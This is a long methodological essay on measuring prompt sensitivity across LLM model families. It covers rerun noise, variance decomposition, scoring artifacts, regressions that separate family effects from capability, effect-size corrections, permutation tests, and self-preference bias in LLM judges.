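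Reruns are still necessary when random sampling is turned off. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, and outcomes still varied, which they attributed to causes such as rounding and server load. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* found very little rerun variation in one Llama model, but that is not evidence about models behind a commercial interface. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) checked such models thoroughly, running 50 unchanged prompts 30 times each on four configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. It completed all the runs within one day and interleaved the configurations so that a temporary problem at one provider would not distort the comparison.

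A study also cannot reuse a noise floor measured on a different task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) scored the same kind of creative output in two ways. Differences between reruns made up 10.6% of the variance in originality and 33.7% of the variance in fluency. For originality, another 12.1% came from models reacting differently to the same prompts. This share is the one that matters when comparing sensitivity, and it was barely larger than the rerun noise.

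To show that one kind of prompt change is especially harmful, researchers also need to compare it with ordinary paraphrasing. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested changes of tone in medical prompts against both reruns and ordinary paraphrases. Some effects exceeded rerun noise but were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing, so they were not evidence of a particular weakness to tone.

Subtracting the noise floor can introduce its own bias. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how much paraphrasing reduces the agreement between a model's verdicts, compared with its agreement on identical prompts. When a model already gives different verdicts on identical prompts, there is less agreement for paraphrasing to reduce, so the measured effect shrinks toward zero. One model in the test gave inconsistent verdicts on more than a fifth of identical prompts. An erratic family could therefore look robust after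 the subtraction, which is a good reason to publish the noise floor next to the difference.

### Splitting variance into difficulty and wording

Romanou and colleagues designed their measure to separate hard questions from sensitivity to wording. They score every question under every perturbation as right (1) or wrong (0), and split the variance of those scores into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D(E_P[Y \mid D])}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{E_D[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)]}_{\text{prompt effects}}$$

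Y is the score, D is the question, and P is the perturbation. The difficulty part is large when a model always passes some questions and always fails others, and the prompt part is large when its answers to the same question switch between right and wrong across perturbations. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total.

The 15 perturbations included typos, added personas, paraphrases, and quotation marks or spaces around the prompt. Prompt effects made up about half of the variance in most of the open-weight Llama and Qwen models, and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They made up over half on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while item difficulty dominated on the other four benchmarks.

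Dividing by total variance accounts for how little a 95% model's results vary, but it ties the measure to the clean score in another way. Suppose model C always passes 90 of 100 questions and passes the other 10 on half of the wordings. Model D always passes 50, always fails 30 and passes 20 on half of the wordings. D flips on twice as many questions, but its brittleness score is only 21%, against 53% for C. C's score is higher because it has no stable failures to enlarge the denominator. Publishing the prompt part of the variance next to the ratio would make such cases visible.

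The estimates are also upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so any rerun noise counts as a prompt effect. If one company's models vary more between reruns than another's, they will look more brittle. And the scores depend on the set of perturbations, because harsher ones raise the prompt part for every model.

Putting quotation marks around the prompt caused some of the largest drops in score. Llama 3.1 8B's average on the six benchmarks fell from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same change lowered Llama's average from 33.1% to 10.7% and Qwen-8B's by about 27 points. Guessing would score roughly 20% to 25%, so lost knowledge alone can't explain Llama's 10.7%. The scorer accepted only answers inside a special tag, and the model most likely often left the tag out. Omitting the tag is a formatting failure, though still a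 real problem for a program that relies on it.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. It tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without having it write an answer. The alternative was to let the model write freely and have Gemini 2.0 Flash decide whether the response matched the answer key.

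On ARC, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with the conventional method and 0.5 points with the judge. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models was 0.30 with the conventional method and 0.92 with the judge. The choice of method also affects how families compare. Qwen-2 was the only open model that didn't vary much more under the conventional method, so a study using that method would have found Qwen far more robust than Gemma. With the judge, Gemma-2 varied slightly less than Qwen-2.

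A judge model isn't always necessary, and it may be biased toward models from its own family. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a parser that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, and the rankings were as stable as with the judge (0.96 for both).

Their conclusion that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation goes too far for individual answers. When people graded 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates, Gemma-2's answers were consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the questions. Its average accuracy was stable because the changes cancelled out. The comparison on multiple-choice questions also changed both the grading method and how the models answered, since they wrote out their answers only in the version with the judge.

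### Which measures to report together

For each model, a family comparison should report the clean and perturbed scores, with separate counts of answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Other researchers can calculate almost any measure of net loss from these. The comparison should also report the change in log-odds, estimated from individual answers and corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Net losses hide changes that cancel out, so the study also needs the share of answers that differ between two wordings and the share that differ between two identical runs. To guard against extraction errors, researchers should check by hand a sample of each family's outputs that the scorer marked as wrong or unreadable. Spread and the per-question relative drop add little to these measures and can easily mislead.

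If one family looks sturdier by absolute drop and the other by log-odds, the data don't show which is sturdier. This conflict can't arise between two models with the same clean score, because the one that scores lower after perturbation has lost more on every one of these scales. The choice of scale therefore matters most in studies whose families barely overlap in capability.

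## Choosing the models and separating the two effects

Whether a study can estimate an adjusted family gap depends mainly on which models it tests. The six invented models below form a usable sample because the two families overlap in capability. Here, capability is accuracy on a separate set of questions, and sensitivity is the share of answers that change when the wording changes.

| Model | Capability | Sensitivity |
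|---|---|---|
| A1 | 60 | 0.40 |
| A2 | 70 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 80 | 0.20 |
| **Family A, average** | **70** | **0.30** |
| B1 | 40 | 0.70 |
| B2 | 50 | 0.60 |
| B3 | 60 | 0.50 |
| **Family B, average** | **50** | **0.60** |

The raw gap is 0.30. Within each family, sensitivity falls by 0.01 for each additional point of capability. B's models are on average 20 points less capable, which accounts for 20 × 0.01 = 0.20 of the gap. The remaining 0.10 is the adjusted gap. Comparing A1 and B3 gives the same gap without any adjustment, since both have a capability of 60 and their sensitivities are 0.40 and 0.50.

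### Why one model per family is not enough

If the study had tested only A2 and B2, it would have found the same raw gap of 0.30 and a 20-point difference in capability. With g for the adjusted gap and s for the fall in sensitivity per point of capability, that leaves one equation with two unknowns:

$$0.30 = g + 20s$$

This equation holds for an adjusted gap of 0.30 with no effect of capability, an adjusted gap of zero with s = 0.015, and the true combination, an adjusted gap of 0.10 with s = 0.01. More questions or more runs would make the estimate of 0.30 more precise but wouldn't rule out any of these combinations.

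Testing one model from each of twenty families would provide a slope for robustness against capability, but no family effect. Each model's distance from the line could be due to its family or only to that model, perhaps because the researchers used the wrong chat format for it. Researchers would need to test a second model from the same family to distinguish these explanations. The slope would also be a doubtful measure of capability's effect, because the developers of stronger models may do other things that make their models robust.

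With several models per family, researchers can estimate the slope within each family, where the developer and much of the training recipe stay the same. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, 2026) chose their models this way to study how math skills carry over between 15 languages. They arranged open-weight models in a grid by family and size, prioritized families with a wide range of sizes, and did not try to include the best performers.

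They also dropped two small models. One exceeded its length limit in 54% of cases, and the other gave nearly empty answers in 95%. Dropping them seems reasonable, especially since they published the results for both. But exclusions like these tend to remove the weakest models and narrow a family's capability range, which is a good reason to set the exclusion rule in advance.

Researchers also shouldn't assume that more capable models lose less accuracy when prompts are perturbed. Enevoldsen and colleagues compared school math problems with versions that had new names and numbers. Accuracy was about 3 points lower on the new versions, and across 705 combinations of model and language, the size of the drop had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.02). New numbers change the right answer, so this isn't strictly a prompt perturbation. Still, if a rewording test showed the same pattern, drops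 measured in accuracy points would need no adjustment for capability.

Near-duplicate models from the same family add little to a sample because they cover little range in capability, and they can make the family look more uniform than it is. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, for example, the two DeepSeek models are V3 and V3.1, successive versions.

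### How much overlap and how many models

Real models scatter around their family's line. If σ is the typical size of that scatter, the standard error of the adjusted gap between two families with M models each is:

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{M} + \frac{D^2}{W}}$$

D is the difference between the two families' average capabilities. W is the sum of the squared differences between each model's capability and its family's average. In the example, M is 3, D is 20 and W is 400. With a scatter of 0.05, the standard error is 0.065, so the gap of 0.10 would be only about one and a half standard errors from zero. Using the matched pair alone gives a slightly larger standard error of 0.071.

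Poor overlap raises the standard error through the second term under the root. Adding another average model to each family (capability 70 for A, 50 for B) would lower the standard error only to 0.061. Adding a weaker A model at 50 and a stronger B model at 70 would lower it to 0.039, because the families would overlap more and each would cover a wider range. When one family is stronger overall, the most useful additions are therefore its small or older models and the other family's best ones, although older models bring back the problem of release dates.

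Rerunning the same models helps much less than adding new ones. If the scatter of 0.05 combines real differences between models of 0.04 with run-to-run noise of 0.03 (the squares add), unlimited reruns would remove the noise and reduce the standard error from 0.065 to 0.052. Adding a second model at each capability level, without any reruns, would reduce it to 0.046.

That arithmetic applies to a comparison of two named families. A claim about families in general, such as that the developer's name predicts robustness better than capability does, needs many families. In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, Piran (2026) simulated a related problem: how often a study would detect that ratings of a model's judgment predict the quality of its decisions better than capability alone. The simulated studies had 6, 8, 10 or 12 families, with two systems each and 192 test scenarios. Systems from the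 same family shared half of the variance in their underlying traits. The analysis predicted each family's results using only the other families, so neither system in a family helped predict the other.

| True improvement in prediction | Families | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate (0.027) | 8 | 51% |
| Moderate (0.027) | 12 | 74% |
| Small (0.017) | 12 | 36% |

The improvement is in the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast. Piran stresses that additional runs cannot substitute for independent families, since repeated testing doesn't make related systems independent. The percentages don't apply directly to robustness studies, because the outcome is different and the simulation leaves out parts of the planned analysis. Piran also doesn't use them to justify choosing twelve families. But they make it doubtful that six families, the number in the persona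 study, could reveal anything except a large effect.

Counting families also requires knowing which ones are independent. Piran groups systems by documented ancestry, including direct fine-tuning and distillation, and doesn't treat unknown ancestry as evidence of independence. By that standard, a sample of models from eight developers could contain only five or six independent families.

### What a matched pair can hide

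Matched pairs are attractive because they need no assumption about the slope. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, relied mainly on one such pair to compare families. Carmichael measured how well a simple classifier can detect a model's errors from its internal activity, beyond what the model's confidence already reveals. This outcome is unrelated to prompts, but the statistical problem is the same, with size in place of capability.

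The main comparison was between the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, which scored 0.263, and Llama 3.2, which scored 0.091. Carmichael trained the classifier seven times on each model, and Qwen's lowest score (0.225) was far above Llama's highest (0.102). These two models clearly differ, but this doesn't show that the families do, because all seven runs for each family used the same model. Carmichael's results for other sizes show how much this matters.

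| Approximate size | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 billion | 0.275 | 0.286 |
| 3 billion | 0.263 | 0.091 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.093 |

A study of only the smallest pair would have found no gap. Scores can also vary irregularly with model size within a family. Pythia is a series of models that share their training data and most of their training method. Its 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.246, while the 410-million and 1.4-billion models on either side of it both scored about 0.11. A straight line through two or three models would miss such a pattern, so researchers should plot each family's models before fitting anything and use matched pairs at several capability levels.

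Pairs also rarely match exactly. With the slope in the worked example, a mismatch of 3 points would shift the gap by 0.03, almost a third of its size. The slope from the full set of models can correct for the mismatch.

### A regression that uses all the models

A regression combines the evidence from all the models. For run r of model m in family f, it is:

$$S_{fmr} = a + b_W(C_{fm} - \bar C_f) + b_B \bar C_f + u_f + v_{fm} + e_{fmr}$$

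The slope $b_W$ describes how sensitivity changes with capability within a family, and the slope $b_B$ describes how a family's average sensitivity changes with its average capability $\bar C_f$. The family term $u_f$ is whatever else the models in a family share, the model term $v_{fm}$ is what is specific to one model, and $e$ is the noise of a single run.

In the worked example, $b_W$ is −0.01. The other parts are much harder to estimate, because each family has only one average. A line with $b_B$ = −0.015 passes exactly through the two averages, with family terms of zero. A flat line with family terms 0.30 apart fits equally well. The model terms could also explain part of the difference. If models typically deviate from their family's line by 0.04, the average of three such deviations will typically be about 0.02, and it will look like a trait of the family.

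The adjusted gap survives the first of these ambiguities. It is

$$(b_B - b_W)(\bar C_B - \bar C_A) + u_B - u_A,$$

which comes to 0.10 under either solution. What two families can't show is whether that 0.10 belongs to these two developers in particular or to a general tendency for families with stronger models to be sturdier. With ten or fifteen families, the averages would scatter around a line, and the scatter would indicate how large the family terms usually are.

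Researchers sometimes fit one line to all the models and compare the residuals. In the example, that line has a slope of −0.013 because it absorbs part of the difference between the families. A's models lie on average 0.02 below it and B's 0.02 above, so the adjusted gap appears to be 0.04 instead of 0.10. Fitting capability and family together avoids this error.

The software usually lets you model families as either fixed or random effects. A fixed effect gives each family its own constant. A random effect treats the families as draws from a common distribution and estimates its spread, which requires a fair number of families. Oberpriller, Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, list rules of thumb for this number that range from five or eight groups in ecology to 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. They simulated plants growing on two to eight mountains. When temperature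 had the same effect on every mountain, choosing fixed or random effects did not change how reliably they could detect that effect.

This is only partly reassuring for family comparisons. Another simulation study, *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, also found that slope estimates are fairly reliable with fewer than five groups, but that estimates of the variation between groups can be biased. In a robustness study, the variation between families is often the main quantity of interest.

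*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) covered three families, and all four of its more elaborate regressions were singular, meaning that the software estimated part of the variation as zero because the data couldn't support it. The problem lay almost entirely in the family term. One regression allowed for six kinds of variation between families, but the data supported only two, which isn't surprising because three families have only two independent differences among them.

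Oberpriller and colleagues recommend starting with random effects and switching to fixed effects if the fit is singular. For a study of two to four named families, using fixed effects from the start is simpler. The model must then omit the term for family-average capability, because the family constants already include it, and the study should report the individual gaps without generalizing to other families.

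The slope may also differ between families. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmarks, gives each family its own starting level and its own slope on model size. Omitting these terms would treat related observations as independent and make the confidence intervals too narrow. Estimating separate slopes requires at least three models per family, preferably more.

Running one model at several settings can widen its family's capability range, but the settings don't count as separate models. Enevoldsen and colleagues ran some models with reasoning on and off, and their analysis nested the two versions within one model and that model within its family. This nesting keeps a family with many versions from counting as many independent observations.

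### How errors in measured capability create a family effect

All of this assumes that the capability scores are accurate. If they contain random error, the regression underestimates the slope and removes too little of the raw gap, so some of the capability effect looks like a family effect.

Imagine that the true adjusted gap were zero. B's models are 20 points less capable, and the raw gap of 0.20 is entirely due to that. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences. If the capability scores have a reliability of 0.7 within families, the estimated slope shrinks from −0.01 to −0.007. The adjustment removes 20 × 0.007 = 0.14, which leaves a false family gap of 0.06. In general:

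$$\text{false gap} = (1 - \text{reliability}) \times \text{the part of the raw gap due to capability}$$

When robustness increases with capability, this error always makes the more capable family look better than it should. In the original example, it would raise the adjusted gap from 0.10 to 0.16.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the same mechanism with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In one batch of 120 days, the correlation between them was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left it at 0.33. A false link like this appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

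Larger samples make the mistake more likely. At a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually accept, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false-positive rate of 7% for 30 observations with strong correlations and 25% for 30,000 observations with weak ones, when the rate should be 5%. In a family comparison, testing more models would narrow the interval around the false gap of 0.06 without moving the gap toward zero.

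The relevant reliability is the one within families, which can be much lower than the overall figure. A capability index may have a reliability of 0.95 across all models because the models range from very weak to very strong. If the variance within families is a sixth of the total, the same error makes up 30% of that variance instead of 5%, and the reliability within families is 0.70.

Matching pairs of models on measured capability doesn't avoid this error. Suppose A1 and B3 both have a measured capability of 60, with the same reliability of 0.7. A1 belongs to a family that averages 70, so its score is probably low by chance, and our best guess of its true capability is 63. B3 belongs to a family that averages 50, and our best guess for it is 57. The two models' true capabilities are therefore about 6 points apart, which produces a false gap of 0.06, the same as in the regression.

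The best remedy is to measure capability better, using more questions and several wordings. Researchers can also correct the slope by dividing it by the measure's reliability (−0.007/0.7 = −0.01). To estimate the reliability, they can score two random halves of the capability questions separately and check how well the scores agree within families. This estimate accounts for error from the choice of questions but not for error from using a general index that poorly reflects capability on the task at hand, so it is worth reporting the adjusted gap for a range of plausible reliabilities. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error and the relationship together, but these often need surprisingly large samples.

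### The share of variance due to family

Instead of a gap, some studies report how much of the variation between models their family accounts for. The usual statistic is eta squared:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{between families}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

SS stands for a sum of squared distances from the overall average. The numerator replaces each model's sensitivity with its family's average. In the worked example, the two sums are 0.135 and 0.175, so family accounts for 77% of the variance. But a straight-line fit of sensitivity on capability accounts for 97% of it. The shares add up to far more than 100% because the more capable models are mostly in family A, so both shares include the variance that family and capability explain in common. Eta squared can therefore be high when capability has a large effect, and even when the adjusted gap is zero.

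Eta squared is also too high in small samples. Any division of models into groups will produce group averages that differ somewhat by chance. With n models in k families and no real differences between families, its expected value is

$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

That is 0.20 for the worked example and 5/14, the 36% mentioned earlier, for the persona study's 15 models in six families. If every family has just one model, eta squared is 1 regardless of the data.

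A corrected version subtracts this chance component:

$$\epsilon^2 = 1 - (1-\eta^2)\frac{n-1}{n-k}$$

This is epsilon squared, which Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, describes as the bias-corrected form of eta squared. Another correction, omega squared, gives lower values. Liu (2022) reports a recommendation to use epsilon squared as a compromise between the other two, although all three have some bias. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends either epsilon squared or omega squared. In the worked example, using epsilon squared lowers the family share from 0.77 to 0.71.

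The correction matters more when the family share is moderate. In the persona study, it lowers the family share for robustness only from 0.96 to 0.94, but it lowers the share for the other measure, how far a model's moral ratings shift from one character to another, from 0.54 to 0.28.

The two statistics suit different purposes. *SafetyRepro* (2026), a study of how test settings change model rankings, uses raw eta squared to divide the variance into shares that add up to 100%, and omega squared to show which setting explains a measurable part of it on its own.

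Comparing shares of variance between groups of models can mislead because the total variance differs between groups. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025), the choice of prompt accounted for 87% of the variance in a GPT model's output and 40% in a Llama model's. Llama's outputs also varied four to seven times as much for other reasons, which would lower the prompt's share even if the prompt had the same absolute effect on both models. The researchers withdrew a conclusion they had based on this comparison.

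Families with only one model also inflate the share of variance attributed to family, because they add to the differences between families but not to the variation within them. Carmichael notes this about a result that attributes 57% of the variance to family. The 14 models in Carmichael's main cross-family table, including three that are the only model from their family, give an eta squared of 0.55. Chance alone would give 0.38, and correcting for it lowers the value to 0.27. Carmichael's own 95% interval for eta squared, from a slightly larger set of 17 models, runs from 0.29, about what chance would produce, to 0.98.

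### Permutation tests and leaving out one family

A permutation test checks whether a family difference is larger than chance would produce. Researchers calculate the difference for the real families. They then shuffle the family labels among the models, recalculate the difference, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

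In the worked example, the six models can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. The real division and the same division with the family labels swapped give the largest raw gap, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Six models split this way can't give a lower p-value, which is another reason to test more models.

The shuffling has to treat each model as one unit. Carmichael did this with the 17 models' average scores, after removing the effect of size, and found a p-value of 0.053. A conventional analysis that treated all the trained classifiers as independent gave 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁹, which Carmichael warns is misleading because classifiers trained on the same model aren't independent. A robustness study would make the same mistake if it counted every question or rerun as separate evidence about a family.

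Removing size or capability before the shuffle can hide part of a real effect, as when the single line above reduced a gap of 0.10 to 0.04. This probably hides little in Carmichael's data, because the families overlap a good deal in size. When families overlap less, it is better to shuffle the residuals from the capability line, add them back to the line's predictions, and refit the full regression with capability and family after each shuffle.

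Leaving out one family at a time shows whether a result depends on a single developer. When Carmichael repeated the permutation test this way, the p-value was 0.125 without GPT-2, 0.061 without Gemma and 0.002 without Llama. Carmichael describes the test as significant in every case, but 0.125 and 0.061 are above the usual threshold of 0.05, as is the 0.053 for the full set, so the evidence that families differ in general is suggestive at best.

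Llama contains both the lowest scores in the whole comparison and one of the higher ones, and this contrast makes up nearly 90% of all the variation within families in the main table. Without Llama, the remaining families look much more uniform, and the corrected family share for that table rises from 0.27 to 0.65. The lower p-value after the exclusion doesn't mean that including Llama was a mistake, since Llama was the best evidence here that models from one developer can differ greatly.

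Researchers can also fit the capability line to the other families and compare its predictions with the excluded family's actual results. In the worked example, a line fitted to family A alone predicts sensitivities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 for the three B models. The actual values are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, each 0.10 higher. Errors of similar size in the same direction suggest a cause shared by the family, while errors in both directions suggest differences between individual models.

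## When one model family judges the answers

The regressions above assume that every model's scores are accurate. If a language model graded the answers, it may have scored those from its own family higher than equally good answers from other families, and even a small, consistent bias of this kind can distort a comparison of robustness.

### How a steady bonus changes the loss

A judge's favoritism inflates both the clean score and the perturbed score. It cancels out of the difference between them if it adds the same number of percentage points to each. With a bonus of 3 points, a fall from 90% to 80% becomes a fall from 93% to 83%, which is still a loss of 10 points.

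If the judge gives one family a bonus that is constant in log-odds, the bonus doesn't cancel when scores are subtracted in percentage points. A bonus of 0.4 log-odds raises 90% to 93.1% and 80% to 85.6%. A favored family whose true score drops from 90% to 80% therefore seems to lose 7.4 points, while a rival with the same true scores and no bonus loses 10.

This happens because a generous judge can raise a score only by passing wrong answers, and perturbation produces more of them. A judge that passes three in ten of its own family's wrong answers has almost the same effect. It raises accuracy from 90% to 93% on the original prompts and from 80% to 86% on the perturbed ones, so a 10-point loss appears to be 7 points.

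The form of the bonus matters more at low scores. The 0.4 log-odds bonus turns a 10-point drop, from 40% to 30%, into a 10.9-point drop, from 49.9% to 39.0%, so the favored family looks slightly more sensitive than it is. A judge that passes 30% of wrong answers would instead shrink the 10-point drop to 7 points.

Measuring losses in log-odds removes a bonus that is constant in log-odds, but not one that is constant in points. The 3-point bonus, for example, raises the measured loss from 0.81 to 1.00 log-odds. A bonus cancels only on the scale where it is constant, and evaluators rarely know which scale that is.

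### When perturbation changes the style of the answers

The bonus may also change between the clean and perturbed prompts. A message full of typos and slang might get a shorter, more casual answer that is just as correct. If the judge gives higher scores to long, structured answers, it will record a loss for any family that adapts its style to the user, but not for one that always writes the same way.

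A judge can even make its own family look more fragile than it is. Suppose it adds 0.4 log-odds to answers in its family's usual style, but only 0.1 to the casual answers. The true fall from 90% to 80% then appears as a fall from 93.1% to 81.6%, or 11.5 points instead of 10.

Which style wins depends on the judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a response-length bias in all of them except Skywork.

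Random errors by the judge matter too, especially for studies that count changed answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two small GPT judges two equivalent versions of their grading instructions. One judge's usual preference was the same under both versions for only 8 of 10 questions, and the other's for only 7. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a judge's own prompt sensitivity can be substantial.

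If a judge misgrades 5% of answers at random, about 9.5% of unchanged answers will seem to flip between right and wrong, and if it misgrades 10%, 18% will. A judge that grades its own family's answers more accurately would therefore make that family look much steadier, even if neither family's answers had changed.

The study of 12 prompt templates by Hua and colleagues gives a small example of a judge affecting measured sensitivity. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash each graded the answers to the ARC questions. For six of the seven models, average accuracy under the two judges differed by 0.2 points or less. The exception was Gemini, whose accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 0.5 points with the GPT judge and 2.0 points with itself as judge. A single template on which the Gemini judge wrongly failed about 7% of Gemini's answers would roughly account for this.

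### The judge-by-candidate matrix

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measures how much judges from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) favor answers from their own family. Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order. Four families make six pairs per prompt, so the judges gave 9,312 verdicts.

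No judge graded its own answers, so any favoritism was toward other models in its family. An answer that won in both orders scored 1, and if the winner changed with the order, each answer scored 0.5. The matrix P(j,c) gives the average score that judges from family j gave to answers from family c.

Within a row, the difference between a judge's support for its own family and for the others can reflect answer quality as well as bias. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families 0.460 on average, a difference of 0.160. The other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly, so some of that difference reflects their quality.

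To separate quality from favoritism, Awuni and colleagues split each cell into parts:

$$P(j,c) = \mu + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here μ is the overall average of 0.5, b is the candidate family's general strength, and γ is the extra support that one judge gives one candidate. There is no term for how much support a judge gives overall, because that total is the same for every judge. The b terms sum to zero, and so do the γ terms in every row and every column.

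For family f, the other three candidates in the row therefore have an average strength of −b_f/3 and an average extra support of −γ_ff/3. The row comparison comes to

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff}),$$

which mixes strength with favoritism. The corrected version reads down the column instead. It keeps the candidate fixed and compares its own family's judge with the other three judges:

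$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

The strength b_f is in both terms, so it cancels.

| Candidate family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Naive row score | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

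The naive score made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, although their corrected lifts are the same. Across the four families, the naive score correlated with ability at 0.95, and the corrected lift at −0.24. Awuni and colleagues estimated ability from the pattern of wins and losses.

All four lifts are positive, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, with an average of 6.7. Some of this lift comes from the other judges' biases. For example, when the Yi judge favors Yi over Qwen, it lowers the support Qwen gets from other judges, which raises Qwen's lift. A neutral judge would be a fairer baseline, and the average lift against it would be about 5 points if all four judges are equally biased.

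Quality differences that the matrix misses don't seem to explain the result. In a regression, the same-family effect was 0.27 log-odds with no controls and 0.30 with controls for quality, length and style. Awuni and colleagues also had people compare a sample of the answers without knowing which models wrote them. Controlling for these human verdicts left the effect in that sample almost unchanged (0.37 before, 0.38 after). The raters often disagreed, though, so this check could miss small differences in quality.

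The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Across 72 versions of the analysis, the average lift was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. The study didn't cover proprietary judges or tasks like math and code where answers can be checked.

### Predictable text and answer order

A judge model may favor answers from its own family because it can predict their text more easily. Awuni and colleagues tested this by having each judge compute the log-probability of each token in the first 400 characters of an answer, given the preceding tokens. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

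Adding this measure to the regression cut the same-family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Awuni and colleagues warn against reading this as the share of the effect caused by predictability. More predictable text may also be better, and adding a variable to this kind of regression can shift the coefficients even if the variable explains none of the effect.

If predictability drives the bonus, perturbation could easily change it. An odd prompt that pushes a model into unusual phrasing would make its answer less predictable to a related judge, and the bonus would shrink. With an open-weight judge, researchers can check this by comparing its log-probabilities for answers to clean and perturbed prompts.

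Answer order was a separate and larger problem. Judges changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped, and the Gemma judge in 78.8%. A judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p regardless of order would reverse itself with probability 2p(1−p), which is at most 50%. Gemma's rate is much higher and would fit a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time.

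If a judge's verdict flips when the two answers swap places, counting the pair as a tie removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in that pair. A robustness study in which a judge compares clean and perturbed answers side by side also needs to use both orders, or whichever answer is always shown first will tend to win.

### Other attempts to separate bias from quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the measure of quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models graded all 5,364 answers. Three people also scored each answer. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, the regression is:

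$$\text{judge's score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j \times \text{human score} + \gamma_j \times \text{own answer} + \lambda_F \times \text{relative's answer} + \text{error}$$

The terms δ and β account for judges that are generally lenient or follow human scores only loosely. The terms γ and λ then measure any favoritism, γ toward the judge's own answers and λ toward answers by other models in its family.

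GPT and Claude judges favored other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favored their own answers, by about the difference between the two models' average scores. Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores than the human scores warranted.

If the human scores are noisy, the regression removes too little of the quality difference, and some of what remains looks like favoritism, just as errors in measured capability can create a false family gap. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that a judge's preference for a certain style or length can look like bias if people don't share it.

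Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) checked for bias without human scores in *CAREBench*, a test of how models respond to prompts that put children at risk. They fitted a regression, with a constant for each judge and each tested model, to 7,489 pass-or-fail verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. These constants account for the judge's strictness and the model's quality, much as the corrected lift does.

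Judges were more lenient toward their own family by 0.35 log-odds, or about 30% lower odds of a failing verdict, which is close to the bonus of 0.4 in the first example. This leniency had little effect on the ranking because the tested models differed by up to 1.8 log-odds, but it would distort a robustness gap of a few points much more easily. The judges seem to have been the only models from their families in this regression, so the result is about judges grading their own answers and may not extend to answers from other models in the same family.

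In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that most of what earlier studies called self-preference is poor judging. They measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own answer when that answer was worse than a rival's. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how likely the judge was to vote for that. A judge that can't solve a problem may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it, so only the difference between the two probabilities is evidence of favoritism.

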